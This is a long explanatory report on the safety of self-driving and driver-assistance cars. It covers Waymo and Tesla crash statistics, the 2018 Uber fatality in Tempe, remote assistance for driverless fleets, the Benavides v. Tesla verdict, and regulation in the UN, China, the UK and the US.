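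Waymo's injury figures look better partly because its cars are often empty. About half of the Waymos in IIHS's 64 crashes had nobody inside, whereas a human-driven car always has at least one person in it. Jang found an injury in 28 per cent of the more serious driverless crashes, but in 44 per cent of those with someone in the car. Raising Waymo's injury crashes in the same proportion would reduce its 82 per cent advantage to roughly 72 per cent. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that its reduction in crashes that set off airbags is just as large.

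All of these comparisons use the average driver, and that average includes people who are drunk, tired or speeding. Teoh and colleagues point out that beating it doesn't make a car "safe". It also doesn't show how Waymo would compare with a sober, fully attentive driver in a new car. An insurance study by Swiss Re and Waymo did include a separate comparison with newer cars. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than people driving recent models, so newer cars explain little of the difference.

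### Tesla's robotaxis

Waymo's results may not apply to other companies, and most don't publish their mileage. Tesla reported 14 robotaxi crashes in Austin in about eight months, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). That is one crash every 57,000 miles, based on an estimated 800,000 miles of driving (Fortune, 2026). By Tesla's own figures, an average driver has a minor collision every 229,000 miles.

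With only 14 crashes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one per 34,000 miles to one per 105,000. Even the lowest rate in that range is higher than the figure for ordinary drivers, but the two may not count the same events. Waymo's 372 reports work out to one per 134,000 miles. Waymo filed them when companies had to report almost any contact, while Tesla's service began as NHTSA was raising the reporting threshold, so one might have expected Tesla to report fewer per mile. However, Waymo's total excludes incidents in car parks and similar cases, which IIHS removed, and nobody has done the same for Tesla's.

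The Austin service also started with human safety monitors in the cars, so this is not a record of purely driverless operation. Tesla has since driven nearly two million miles unsupervised. At the crash rate Waymo uses for human drivers in Austin, people would have about six injury crashes over that distance, enough to reveal a large difference but not a small one.

### How many miles are enough

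Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so comparing death rates takes many more miles of driving. If human driving causes *r* deaths per mile, a fleet with the same rate has a probability of e^(−*rn*) of causing no deaths in *n* miles. Setting this probability at 5 per cent gives *rn* = 3.0, so a fleet must drive about 3/*r* miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate is below the human one. At 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the recent US rate, that is 250 million miles. At 1.1 deaths, it is 273 million.

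Once deaths have occurred, a larger number replaces the 3. The last column of this table uses a human rate that is a better comparison for a robotaxi fleet. On ordinary streets in Waymo's four cities, IIHS counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is higher than the national death rate partly because it counts vehicles, and two vehicles can be involved in the same death.

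| Deaths or fatal crashes so far | Replaces the 3 | Miles needed at 1.2 deaths per 100 million | Miles needed at 2.2 vehicles in fatal crashes per 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 250 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 4.7 | 395 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 6.3 | 525 million | 286 million |
| 3 | 7.8 | 646 million | 352 million |

Waymo does not report deaths separately and says it hasn't driven far enough to test for a difference. The last column shows that 271 million miles would be enough if its cars had been in at most one fatal crash, but not if they had been in two. Waymo was driving more than four million miles a week when ArenaEV's *Autonomous EVs outperform human drivers according to Waymo safety data* appeared, so it should pass the remaining thresholds within months unless there are further deaths.

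A fleet can easily fail the test even if it is safer than human drivers. A fleet with half the human death rate would have only a 22 per cent chance of driving 250 million miles without a death, and one with a fifth of the human rate would have only a 55 per cent chance. The calculation also assumes that all the miles are relevant to the car now on the road, although Waymo has changed its software and vehicles along the way.

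In early July 2026, Harkey told WTOP that researchers would need "a lot more data over a more extended period of time" to compare autonomous vehicles with people, perhaps several more years' worth. About two weeks later his institute, IIHS, published its Waymo study, and he said in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that "on a limited scale, these driverless cars are safer than human drivers". The two statements are compatible if the first was about driverless cars in general, since most companies don't publish the mileage figures needed to judge their cars.

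Waymo's cars have driven enough miles to compare their injury crash rate with that of human drivers. At 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, human drivers would have about 1,000 over the same distance. People drive trillions of miles each year, but Waymo argues that its own mileage is still large enough, because the statistical strength of the comparison depends on the number of events in the smaller fleet and the size of the difference. That is right for injuries on city streets where Waymo has driven, but it doesn't settle the death rate or how the cars would do on freeways or in snow.

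### Nobody has tested the two designs side by side

No study has compared the two designs on the same roads with the same drivers. The IIHS studies of partial automation compare cars with and without the equipment, mostly on highways, while the Waymo studies compare a taxi fleet with other drivers on city streets. Comparing Waymo's 82 per cent with Tesla's 40 to 69 per cent doesn't show which design is safer, because the roads, the human drivers and the definitions of a crash all differ.

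Waymo is better placed than anyone to compare crash rates with and without a supervising driver, because it runs its software both ways. IIHS found 25 police-reportable Waymo crashes with a supervising driver and 64 without one. But Waymo publishes only its driverless miles, so outsiders can't calculate the crash rate with a supervising driver.

In the crash reports from all companies, the automated car hit the other party in 4 of 53 police-reportable crashes with a safety driver on board, and in 17 of 105 without one. Safety drivers may be preventing some of the crashes that the software would cause, though with so few cases the difference could easily be chance. They are also trained and paid to watch the road, so even a clear difference would be weak evidence of how well ordinary owners would supervise their cars.

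## The people that driverless services still depend on

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had converted to drive itself hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was testing the car with one employee at the wheel, a safety driver who was trained and paid to watch the road but was not watching it. Uber wanted software that could eventually drive without anyone's help, but until then it relied on a person to catch the software's mistakes, as the maker of a Level 2 car does.

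### The death in Tempe

The employee had put her phone at the bottom of the centre console, where it streamed a television show for the whole trip. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), she looked down towards the phone for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the stretch of road where the crash happened one lap later.

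| Seconds before impact | Software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her 350 feet away and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.6 to 1.2 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", ignoring her earlier positions after each switch | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency but holds back the brakes for one second | Looking down |
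| About 1 | Still holding back the brakes | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Has not braked hard | Starts to steer |

Uber had added the one-second delay so that the car would not brake hard for false alarms and the safety driver could take over. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the crash altogether. By then it was too late to prevent the crash, so the software did not brake hard, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

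Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's path, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. With Volvo's braking on, the car would have avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph before hitting her in the other three.

An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond. The safety driver could evidently respond to a warning. About 19 minutes before the crash, with the show already playing, the software signalled that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later, which is close to the average in the takeover experiments. But the software gave no useful warning about the pedestrian, so the safety driver had to notice the woman without help.

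The safety driver had completed at least three weeks of training, had ridden this test route 73 times with the software driving, and had received a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. Uber told its safety drivers to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. It also pointed a camera at them, but supervisors rarely looked at the video, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Even so, supervisors had caught 18 safety drivers breaking the phone rule in under a year. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this driver's video.

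Uber had also removed a second employee from its test cars about five months before the crash. One person used to watch the road while the other recorded events on a laptop. After simplifying the recording, Uber gave both jobs to one person, which let it put more cars on the road. The NTSB pointed out that the second person could also have spotted a hazard or reminded the driver what the job was.

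The NTSB named the safety driver's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, poor supervision and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with weak state oversight and the actions of the pedestrian, who had taken methamphetamine. It called the long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. That is plausible, but the driver had set up the phone before she left the garage, so her attention did not just drift. In the last three minutes, she looked down 23 times, seven of them for at least three seconds, so a camera that raised the alarm during the trip could have caught her whether or not complacency was the cause.

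### Supervising the supervisors

Three months later, a Waymo minivan hit the median of a freeway near the company's offices in Mountain View, California. According to Quartz's *Waymo's self-driving car crashed because its human driver fell asleep*, which draws on a report in The Information, the only safety driver seemed to doze off after about an hour and touched the accelerator, which switched off the software. He did not respond to a bell or a second audio alert before the crash. Nobody was hurt.

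Waymo gave up on having car owners supervise its software after an employee fell asleep in its commuter trial. Yet it later cut the number of safety drivers in each test car from two to one. After the minivan crash, it put two people in each car on night shifts.

Uber went further when it resumed testing in December 2018, at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop. It put a second person back in the car and limited time at the wheel to four hours a shift, with a break after two. A new camera system chimed and sent a report to a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber also left Volvo's emergency braking on and stopped suppressing its own.

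Human factors researchers recommend much the same remedies for ordinary drivers, and an employer can enforce them more strictly. For example, an employer can put a colleague in the passenger seat, which a carmaker can't do for every car it sells. The two crashes show that developers of driverless cars must plan for safety drivers losing attention, though they don't show how often this happens.

Tesla is going through this stage now. It put safety monitors in its first robotaxis in Austin, then began offering some rides without them. It paused those rides in late January 2026, according to *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention* (Tangermann, 2026). It later resumed them, though its Bay Area cars still carry safety drivers. Futurism has reported that a passenger found a Tesla robotaxi's safety driver asleep at the wheel.

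### What happens when a Waymo asks for help

Once the safety driver has gone, the company still employs people to give remote assistance. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing to California's utilities regulator, and the company's public statements describe the process roughly like this:

1. The software meets something unusual, such as an obstruction in the road, and sends a request to a remote agent. For most requests in everyday driving, Waymo says, the car manages to carry on by itself.
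2. The agent looks at live video from the car's outside cameras. Waymo aims to answer within seconds.
3. The agent gives information or a suggestion, such as which lane to use or a path around the obstruction.
4. The software decides whether to follow the suggestion, and can reject it.
5. If no timely answer comes, or the car can't continue, it is supposed to bring itself to a safe stop, usually at the side of the road. Waymo may then send another car for the passengers and a crew or tow truck for the first one.

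Waymo's Event Response Team, which handles crashes and other incidents, is an exception to the rule that staff only advise. It can remotely move a stopped car a very short distance at very low speed, for example from a freeway lane onto the shoulder. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only this team, based in the United States, can do so.

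Tesla gives its remote staff more control. It told Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, that they can take over a car and drive it at up to 10 mph, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). This seems to contradict a Tesla vice president, who told a Senate hearing in February that nobody could access the driving controls from outside the car, though he may have been talking only about hackers.

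Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. About half work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). With about 43 cars per agent, the agents cannot be watching every car for mistakes.

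None of the seven companies that Markey questioned would say how often their cars need help, but Waymo's staffing limits how much help its cars can get. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide about 706,000 minutes of work a week. Waymo gave over 400,000 rides a week, so its agents could spend at most about 1.8 minutes on each ride, which involved roughly ten miles of driving, including the miles between passengers. That is too little time for the agents to be driving the cars, but if a request takes half a minute, they could still answer three or four per ride. The staffing figures can't show whether a Waymo car needs help once a week or several times an hour.

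Markey's office is particularly worried about overseas staff, who need a local driving licence but not an American one. It also notes that signals take 250 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and overseas staff, against 150 within the United States. If the delay is the same in both directions, using overseas staff adds a fifth of a second to each exchange, during which a car at 30 mph travels about nine feet. That could matter a lot if someone were steering remotely, but it matters much less for advice that takes an agent several seconds to give, and hardly at all if the car is waiting at the kerb.

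Those seconds of thought can be a problem, because the scene may change before the answer arrives. The companies all told Senator Edward J. Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice, but that check failed in at least one case. The NTSB found that a Waymo illegally passed a school bus that was loading students with its stop sign out, after relying on wrong information from a remote agent. Markey's office asked whether a slow connection or an agent unfamiliar with American rules was to blame, but its report leaves both questions unanswered.

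Remote staff also need protection from fatigue and distraction. Aurora (2026), a driverless truck company, told Markey that its remote staff work 12-hour shifts and must leave their desks during breaks. It restricts personal phones and idle conversation in their workspace, and trains them to manage fatigue. Their task should require less constant attention than a safety driver's, because they respond to requests instead of watching for rare errors. But someone near the end of a 12-hour night shift may still give a poor answer.

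### When many cars need help at once

Every car with a driver has someone in it who can take over, whereas the cars in a driverless fleet share a small remote staff. That works well as long as the cars run into trouble at different times. Futurism reported that Waymos caused traffic jams across San Francisco when a power cut hit the city in December 2025.

An invented example shows how quickly remote help can run short. Suppose a service has 1,000 cars working in a city and 70 remote agents. Each car normally needs half a minute of help once an hour, which eight or nine agents can handle. Then the traffic lights fail, and each car needs half a minute of help at a junction after every three minutes of driving. The 70 agents can release 140 cars a minute. Each car drives for three minutes before it stops again, so only 420 are moving at any time. The other 580 are stopped, and each waits more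 than three and a half minutes before an agent looks at its request.

Clearing the queue would take about 143 agents, or 77 if the software could handle half the junctions without help. Improving how the cars handle traffic lights that have gone out would therefore do nearly as much as doubling the staff, and the benefit would carry over to a larger fleet.

Waymo says in its January filing that when one car meets an unexpected road closure, the company can quickly reroute the rest of the fleet. That helps with a blocked street, but much less with a citywide disruption. Waymo also says that it has a team that prepares for events affecting many cars, and that it is looking for ways to work more closely with local emergency managers.

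In *The Handoff Problem (Updated)*, the blogger dshr (2026) roughly estimated that Tesla would need almost 2,000 remote staff on duty to give its customers the same kind of support, assuming they use Full Self-Driving only 5 per cent as intensively as Waymo uses its cars. With the later figures of 1.74 million customers and 3,000 Waymos, the estimate is about 2,030. It also assumes, generously, that Tesla's software would need help no more often than Waymo's. That is a large staff, but less than one person for every 850 customers, so the larger difficulty may be a storm or power cut that affects many customers at once.

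### Passengers, pedestrians, other drivers and emergency crews

Taking the driver out of the car leaves everyone around it behaving as before. Waymo has made design choices for at least four groups of people:

- **Passengers** may open a door without looking. If the car detects a cyclist or anyone else approaching, it gives a visual and an audible alert.
- **Pedestrians** can't catch a driver's eye before they step into the road. A symbol on the roof shows them that the car is giving way.
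- **Other drivers** may not understand why a car has stopped in front of them. A symbol facing backwards shows that it is waiting for a passenger to board.
- **Emergency crews** may need to move a car that has nobody in it. A code on the window connects them to a hotline, and Waymo's staff can authorise the police to drive the car by hand.

The last of these is a takeover by a police officer who has just arrived. Waymo says it has trained more than 11,500 emergency workers in California to deal with its cars. Its filing describes what the alerts and symbols do, but not how much they change people's behaviour.

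The Tempe crash shows what can happen when designers don't account for something people commonly do. Uber's software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, even though Uber used motorised dummies to train its safety drivers for them and the drivers said they met such pedestrians routinely. The wide median next to the crash site had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, along with signs telling people not to cross there. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks that are hard to walk on. Uber changed its software to allow for people crossing anywhere. In a simulation of the crash, the new version began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the pedestrian.

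Designers of driverless cars therefore still have to consider foreseeable misuse, but by people who never agreed to any instructions, such as a child who runs into the street. A carmaker can't instruct that child the way it can tell an owner to watch the road, even if telling the owner does little good.

### Can the car really be its own fallback?

The companies reply that none of these people is an immediate fallback, because the car must be able to stop safely without them. Aurora says its safety requirements include that a truck should be no less safe if a remote assistant fails to answer for any reason. The truck might, for example, pull off the freeway.

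Much of the evidence suggests that Waymo's cars don't often depend on remote staff to avoid collisions. An agent who takes several seconds to answer can't prevent a crash that is one second away, and 70 agents can't watch 3,000 cars. Waymo's rate of injury crashes on city streets is low, even though it includes any harm from slow, missing or mistaken advice. That would be hard to explain if the cars often needed remote help to avoid crashing.

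The evidence that a stopped car is always safe is weaker. Waymo expects that a car may sometimes get stuck in a freeway lane, so it has a way to move it out. A car stuck there could be hit, as in San Antonio, where the Ford hit a car stopped in its lane at night. The crash comparisons that favour Waymo leave out freeways, so they are of little use in judging this risk. In a city, hundreds of cars could each stop safely but together block an ambulance.

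The school bus case is a different kind of exception because the car could presumably have stayed where it was, but the remote agent's mistake helped set it moving. Software checks on the agent's advice protect people only if the software can detect bad advice, and here its own uncertainty had triggered the request for help.

A safe stop also depends on the car detecting that something is wrong. Uber's software tracked the woman in Tempe for 4.4 seconds before it recognised an emergency. A driverless car with the same fault would not have requested help or begun to stop during that time, however many people were waiting to help. Yet the software kept changing its classification of her, and Uber could have programmed the car to slow down when that happened.

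## Who is responsible when inattention was predictable

Prosecutors in Arizona charged the safety driver over the death in Tempe and found no basis for charging Uber. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation. Few people would call her blameless, but Uber had given her a job that people do badly. Carmakers put customers in a similar position when they sell a Level 2 system and tell drivers to watch the road, knowing that some won't. In 2025, a Florida jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* had to decide whether such a warning was enough.

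### A dropped phone in Key Largo

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes a crash on 25 April 2019, when George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home to Key Largo with Autopilot on. Autopilot's cruise control kept the car to 45 mph on a two-lane rural road, but McGee pressed the accelerator to go 62 mph. The car kept steering itself, and the dashboard displayed a message that the cruise control would no longer brake. About a minute later, the car reached a T-junction with a stop sign while McGee was reaching for a phone he had dropped. It ran through the junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing next to it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

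McGee agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, which is 11 seconds at 62 mph. The car had detected the stop sign, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, yet it did not brake or sound a warning. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before impact and showed a visual alert, which could not help McGee because he was looking at the floor.

In the three months McGee had owned the car, it had locked him out of Autopilot 23 times for inattention. Each lockout lasted only until he shifted into park and back into drive, so he often pulled over, did that and carried on. On his last trip, he had already been locked out once and was one chime away from another lockout.

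### The argument for shared responsibility

The case against Tesla, or any maker in its position, has three steps:

1. The driver's lapse was foreseeable.
2. The maker could have made the lapse less likely, or less harmful, at a reasonable cost.
3. A maker that could foresee a harm and reduce it cheaply, but didn't, shares responsibility for the harm, even if the driver was also at fault.

The evidence that Tesla could have foreseen drivers' inattention was strong. After the Williston crash in 2016, the NTSB had asked Tesla to limit where Autopilot would work and to check drivers' attention better, and Tesla had not replied. Tesla had also recorded all 23 of McGee's lockouts. Business groups supporting Tesla's appeal reply in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that reckless drivers have existed as long as cars have, and that if foreseeing misuse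 were enough to create liability, makers would be insuring everyone against every accident. The plaintiffs' own experts conceded that people use phones in ordinary cars too, and other drivers have run the same stop sign without Autopilot.

The Utah field study partly supports this reply, since its drivers texted about as much on days without automation as on days with it. But the argument's first step doesn't depend on Autopilot having caused McGee to reach for his phone. At Level 2 the driver's attention is part of the design, so the maker has to ask how often that attention fails, just as it would ask how often a brake fails.

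The second step concerns the drawbacks of adding safeguards. The plaintiffs said the car should have had geofencing (a block on using Autopilot outside the roads it was designed for), a camera to watch the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The Chamber answers that none of these was customary in 2019, and that Florida judges a product by what was technically possible when it was made. It adds that braking for objects beside the road would cause false alarms and rear-end collisions. Its point about braking is fair, and Ford gave a similar reason for limiting its own system.

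The reply is weaker on the other two features. Mary Cummings, by then at George Mason University, testified for the plaintiffs that other carmakers were already using geofencing, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla Failed to Stop Autopilot Misuse, Safety Expert Testifies* (2025). GM's Super Cruise had combined mapped highways with a driver-facing camera since 2017. One rival's product shows what was possible, though it doesn't establish an industry custom. A longer lockout would have cost even less, because Tesla was already counting McGee's lockouts. Cummings thought the changes in the 2023 recall would "probably" have suspended him from Autopilot on the day of the crash.

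Strict monitoring could also lead to more deaths if it annoys people into giving up a system that was protecting them. Suppose a system halves the crash rate compared with driving by hand, and stricter monitoring would cut the rate with the system on by another tenth. The stricter version does more harm than good if drivers go back to driving by hand for more than 9 per cent of the miles they drove with the system on. If the system is only 20 per cent safer than driving by hand, the threshold rises to 29 per cent. If it is no safer, losing users does no harm. Tesla's own crash figures resemble the first case, while the IIHS studies haven't shown that Level 2 adds any benefit beyond that of emergency braking. A maker that uses this argument to defend weaker monitoring therefore needs better evidence that its system helps.

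Tesla could dispute the third step by saying that McGee had agreed to supervise the car. He had to accept conditions on the screen before using the automatic steering for the first time, and the car reminded him to hold the wheel each time he switched it on. He testified that he knew it was his job to see a stop sign. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that nobody needs a warning about a danger as obvious as speeding through a junction while looking for a phone.

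Judge Beth Bloom thought this missed the point because, while everyone knows distracted driving is dangerous, it may not be obvious that Autopilot won't save a distracted driver. McGee thought of it as a "copilot" and expected it to stop for a parked car. He could therefore accept that he was responsible and still trust the car too much. Bloom also cited Musk's public claims, including his 2019 prediction about hands on the wheel, as a reason an ordinary buyer might do the same.

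Tesla's on-screen messages told drivers what to do without mentioning injury or death, so Bloom treated them as instructions rather than warnings. The manual mentioned both, but McGee had never read it, which in Florida would usually defeat a claim of inadequate warnings. Bloom let the claim go ahead because the plaintiffs argued that Tesla's electronic manual was too hard to access.

Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders and had not agreed to anything, regardless of what McGee had agreed to. A driver's promise to pay attention might reasonably limit what the driver can claim from the maker, but it is much harder to see why it should limit what a bystander can claim.

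### The verdict and the appeal

Bloom's order decided only that a reasonable jury could find for the plaintiffs. In August 2025 the jury found for them, holding McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. It set Tesla's share of the compensation at $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, which implies total losses of about $129 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

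It made a large difference that the victims were bystanders. In most states, a driver who was 67 per cent to blame would have collected nothing (Marquette University Law School, *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, 2025). Most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla (Marquette University Law School, *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*). The lawsuit over the Mountain View driver's death was settled just before trial.

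The punitive damages are the most vulnerable part of the verdict. Florida allows them against a carmaker only for something like "a reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter". In February 2025 a Florida appeals court refused to allow them in *Tesla v. Banner*, which arose from the Delray Beach crash. It reasoned that Autopilot was state of the art, met all industry and regulatory standards and came with repeated warnings. Bloom replied that *Banner* was at an earlier stage of litigation, and that she had evidence of what Tesla knew, what its rivals had achieved and what Tesla itself could have fixed. The two crashes happened within two months of each other, so the courts were judging much the same product.

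Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026), and Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked that court to overturn the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). Three times Tesla's share of the compensation would be about $128 million. In November, Tesla was still urging the court to throw out the verdict (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

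The jury's 67–33 split is a judgement about how reasonably each side behaved, including whether Tesla acted acceptably given what it knew and could have changed. Researchers can't settle that question by filming drivers. The split doesn't mean that Autopilot created a third of the danger, or that a better design would prevent a third of such crashes. Nobody can rerun the trip in an ordinary car, and Cummings conceded that it would be speculative to say McGee would have left his phone alone without Autopilot. One trial also can't show how often drivers stop watching the road.

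### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control over it. The operator takes the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples was the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, where operators got much of the blame even though a control-room light had misled them about a valve.

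The Tempe prosecution fits this description well, because the safety driver was convicted and Uber was not. But some of these people probably had more than "little real control," and the idea should not excuse them. The safety driver in Tempe chose to stream a show. McGee chose to speed, had restarted Autopilot after repeated lockouts, and could have prevented the crash by looking up at almost any time in the last several seconds.

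Elish could reply that control at one moment is the wrong test, because the job was to stay alert for months while almost nothing happened. That is a reasonable defence of someone whose attention drifts, but a poor one of someone who sets up a video before leaving the garage. She also claims only that people take more than their fair share of blame, which implies that they deserve some. But her idea doesn't provide a way to work out the fair share, so people could disagree about whether the 67 per cent in *Benavides* shows a crumple zone or a jury that refused to create one.

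### The names Autopilot and Full Self-Driving

In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted an administrative judge's finding that Tesla had misled buyers about what its cars could do by using the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). Tesla's website had also described a system designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars for 30 days. The DMV dropped the proposed manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name Autopilot before it would suspend sales.

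Tesla had already switched to the name "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It then stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and avoided the suspension (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). The same month, it sued to reverse the ruling. Tesla argued in a filing that nobody could buy or use the features without seeing clear and repeated statements that they did not make the car autonomous (quoted in the Los Angeles Times, *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators*, 2026). It also complained that the DMV had never proved any Californian was confused (Asianet Newsable, *Tesla Hits Back At California DMV For Forcing Rebrand Of Driver Assistance*).

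Tesla has a point about the evidence. In *Benavides*, Cummings admitted she had no empirical data showing that the name Autopilot confused users. The court record did include a survey Tesla had commissioned in Germany, in which 47 of 675 drivers, or 7 per cent, thought the car could drive itself. A regulator could reasonably worry about 7 per cent of a large number of customers. But the survey measured beliefs, so it can't show whether those 47 drivers watched the road less than the others.

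Legal claims that depend on who saw or relied on Tesla's wording have done worse than the DMV's successful case, which was about the wording itself. On 16 October 2026 the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled that thousands of California buyers could not sue together over Tesla's claim that its cars had the hardware for full self-driving, because it was unclear who had seen the claim (Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026)). The ruling did not decide whether the claim was false, and the buyers have asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*. Bloom had dismissed the *Benavides* plaintiffs' claim for negligent misrepresentation because the victims had not relied on anything Tesla said.

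### Rules that divide the work in advance

Courts assign responsibility after a crash, but regulators can assign it beforehand. The main sets of rules differ in what they require of the person in the driver's seat.

| Rules | What the person must be able to do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 171, on driver control assistance systems | Keep supervising, with the car checking and issuing warnings | In force since September 2024 where countries apply it |
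| China's mandatory standard for assisted driving | Keep supervising, or lose the system for a time | Draft published in September 2025, with a proposed start in 2027 |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Respond to a request to take over | Law since May 2024; government plans full operation in the second half of 2027 |
| US federal rules for partial automation | Keep supervising, with no federal standard for how the car should help | No standard |

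The UN regulation covers Level 2 systems in the European Union and other places that have adopted it. It requires the car to monitor whether the driver is engaged and escalate its warnings if not, and the maker to guard against reasonably foreseeable misuse. The approval process therefore includes the first two steps of the argument against Tesla. But the regulation still relies on enough reminders making drivers supervise well, and the field studies have not shown that they do.

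China tightened its approach after a Xiaomi car crashed in March 2025, killing three people. The car's assisted-driving system had been in use shortly before the crash. The industry ministry told carmakers to stop advertising such systems as autonomous. Its draft standard would make cars check drivers' hands and eyes, and temporarily disable assistance for drivers who keep ignoring warnings. Such a rule would have targeted drivers like McGee, who could cancel a lockout by moving the gear selector. It relies less on drivers' goodwill than a warning does, but still assumes that the threat of losing the system will make people watch the road rather than do just enough to pass the checks.

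The British act instead makes a company responsible for how a car drives once the authorities have approved it as self-driving. The person in the driver's seat, called the "user-in-charge", can't be prosecuted for the car's driving while the system is on. If the car signals that person to take over, the protection ends when the time allowed runs out. The user-in-charge therefore has no duty to notice a silent failure, which is the task people do worst. The act still assumes that they can respond to the signal in time, and the takeover experiments suggest that most can but a few will need longer than ten seconds. This protection doesn't cover Level 2 cars in Britain, whose drivers are responsible throughout.

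In the United States, Level 2 drivers have the same duty to supervise, but unless regulators order a recall, juries largely decide how well a car must monitor them. The Chamber argues that engineers and safety regulators should oversee design choices instead. It also stresses that McGee's car met or exceeded every industry standard that applied in 2019. That is a weak defence of the car's driver monitoring, because no federal standard covered whether a driver with 23 lockouts in three months should have been able to switch Autopilot back on.
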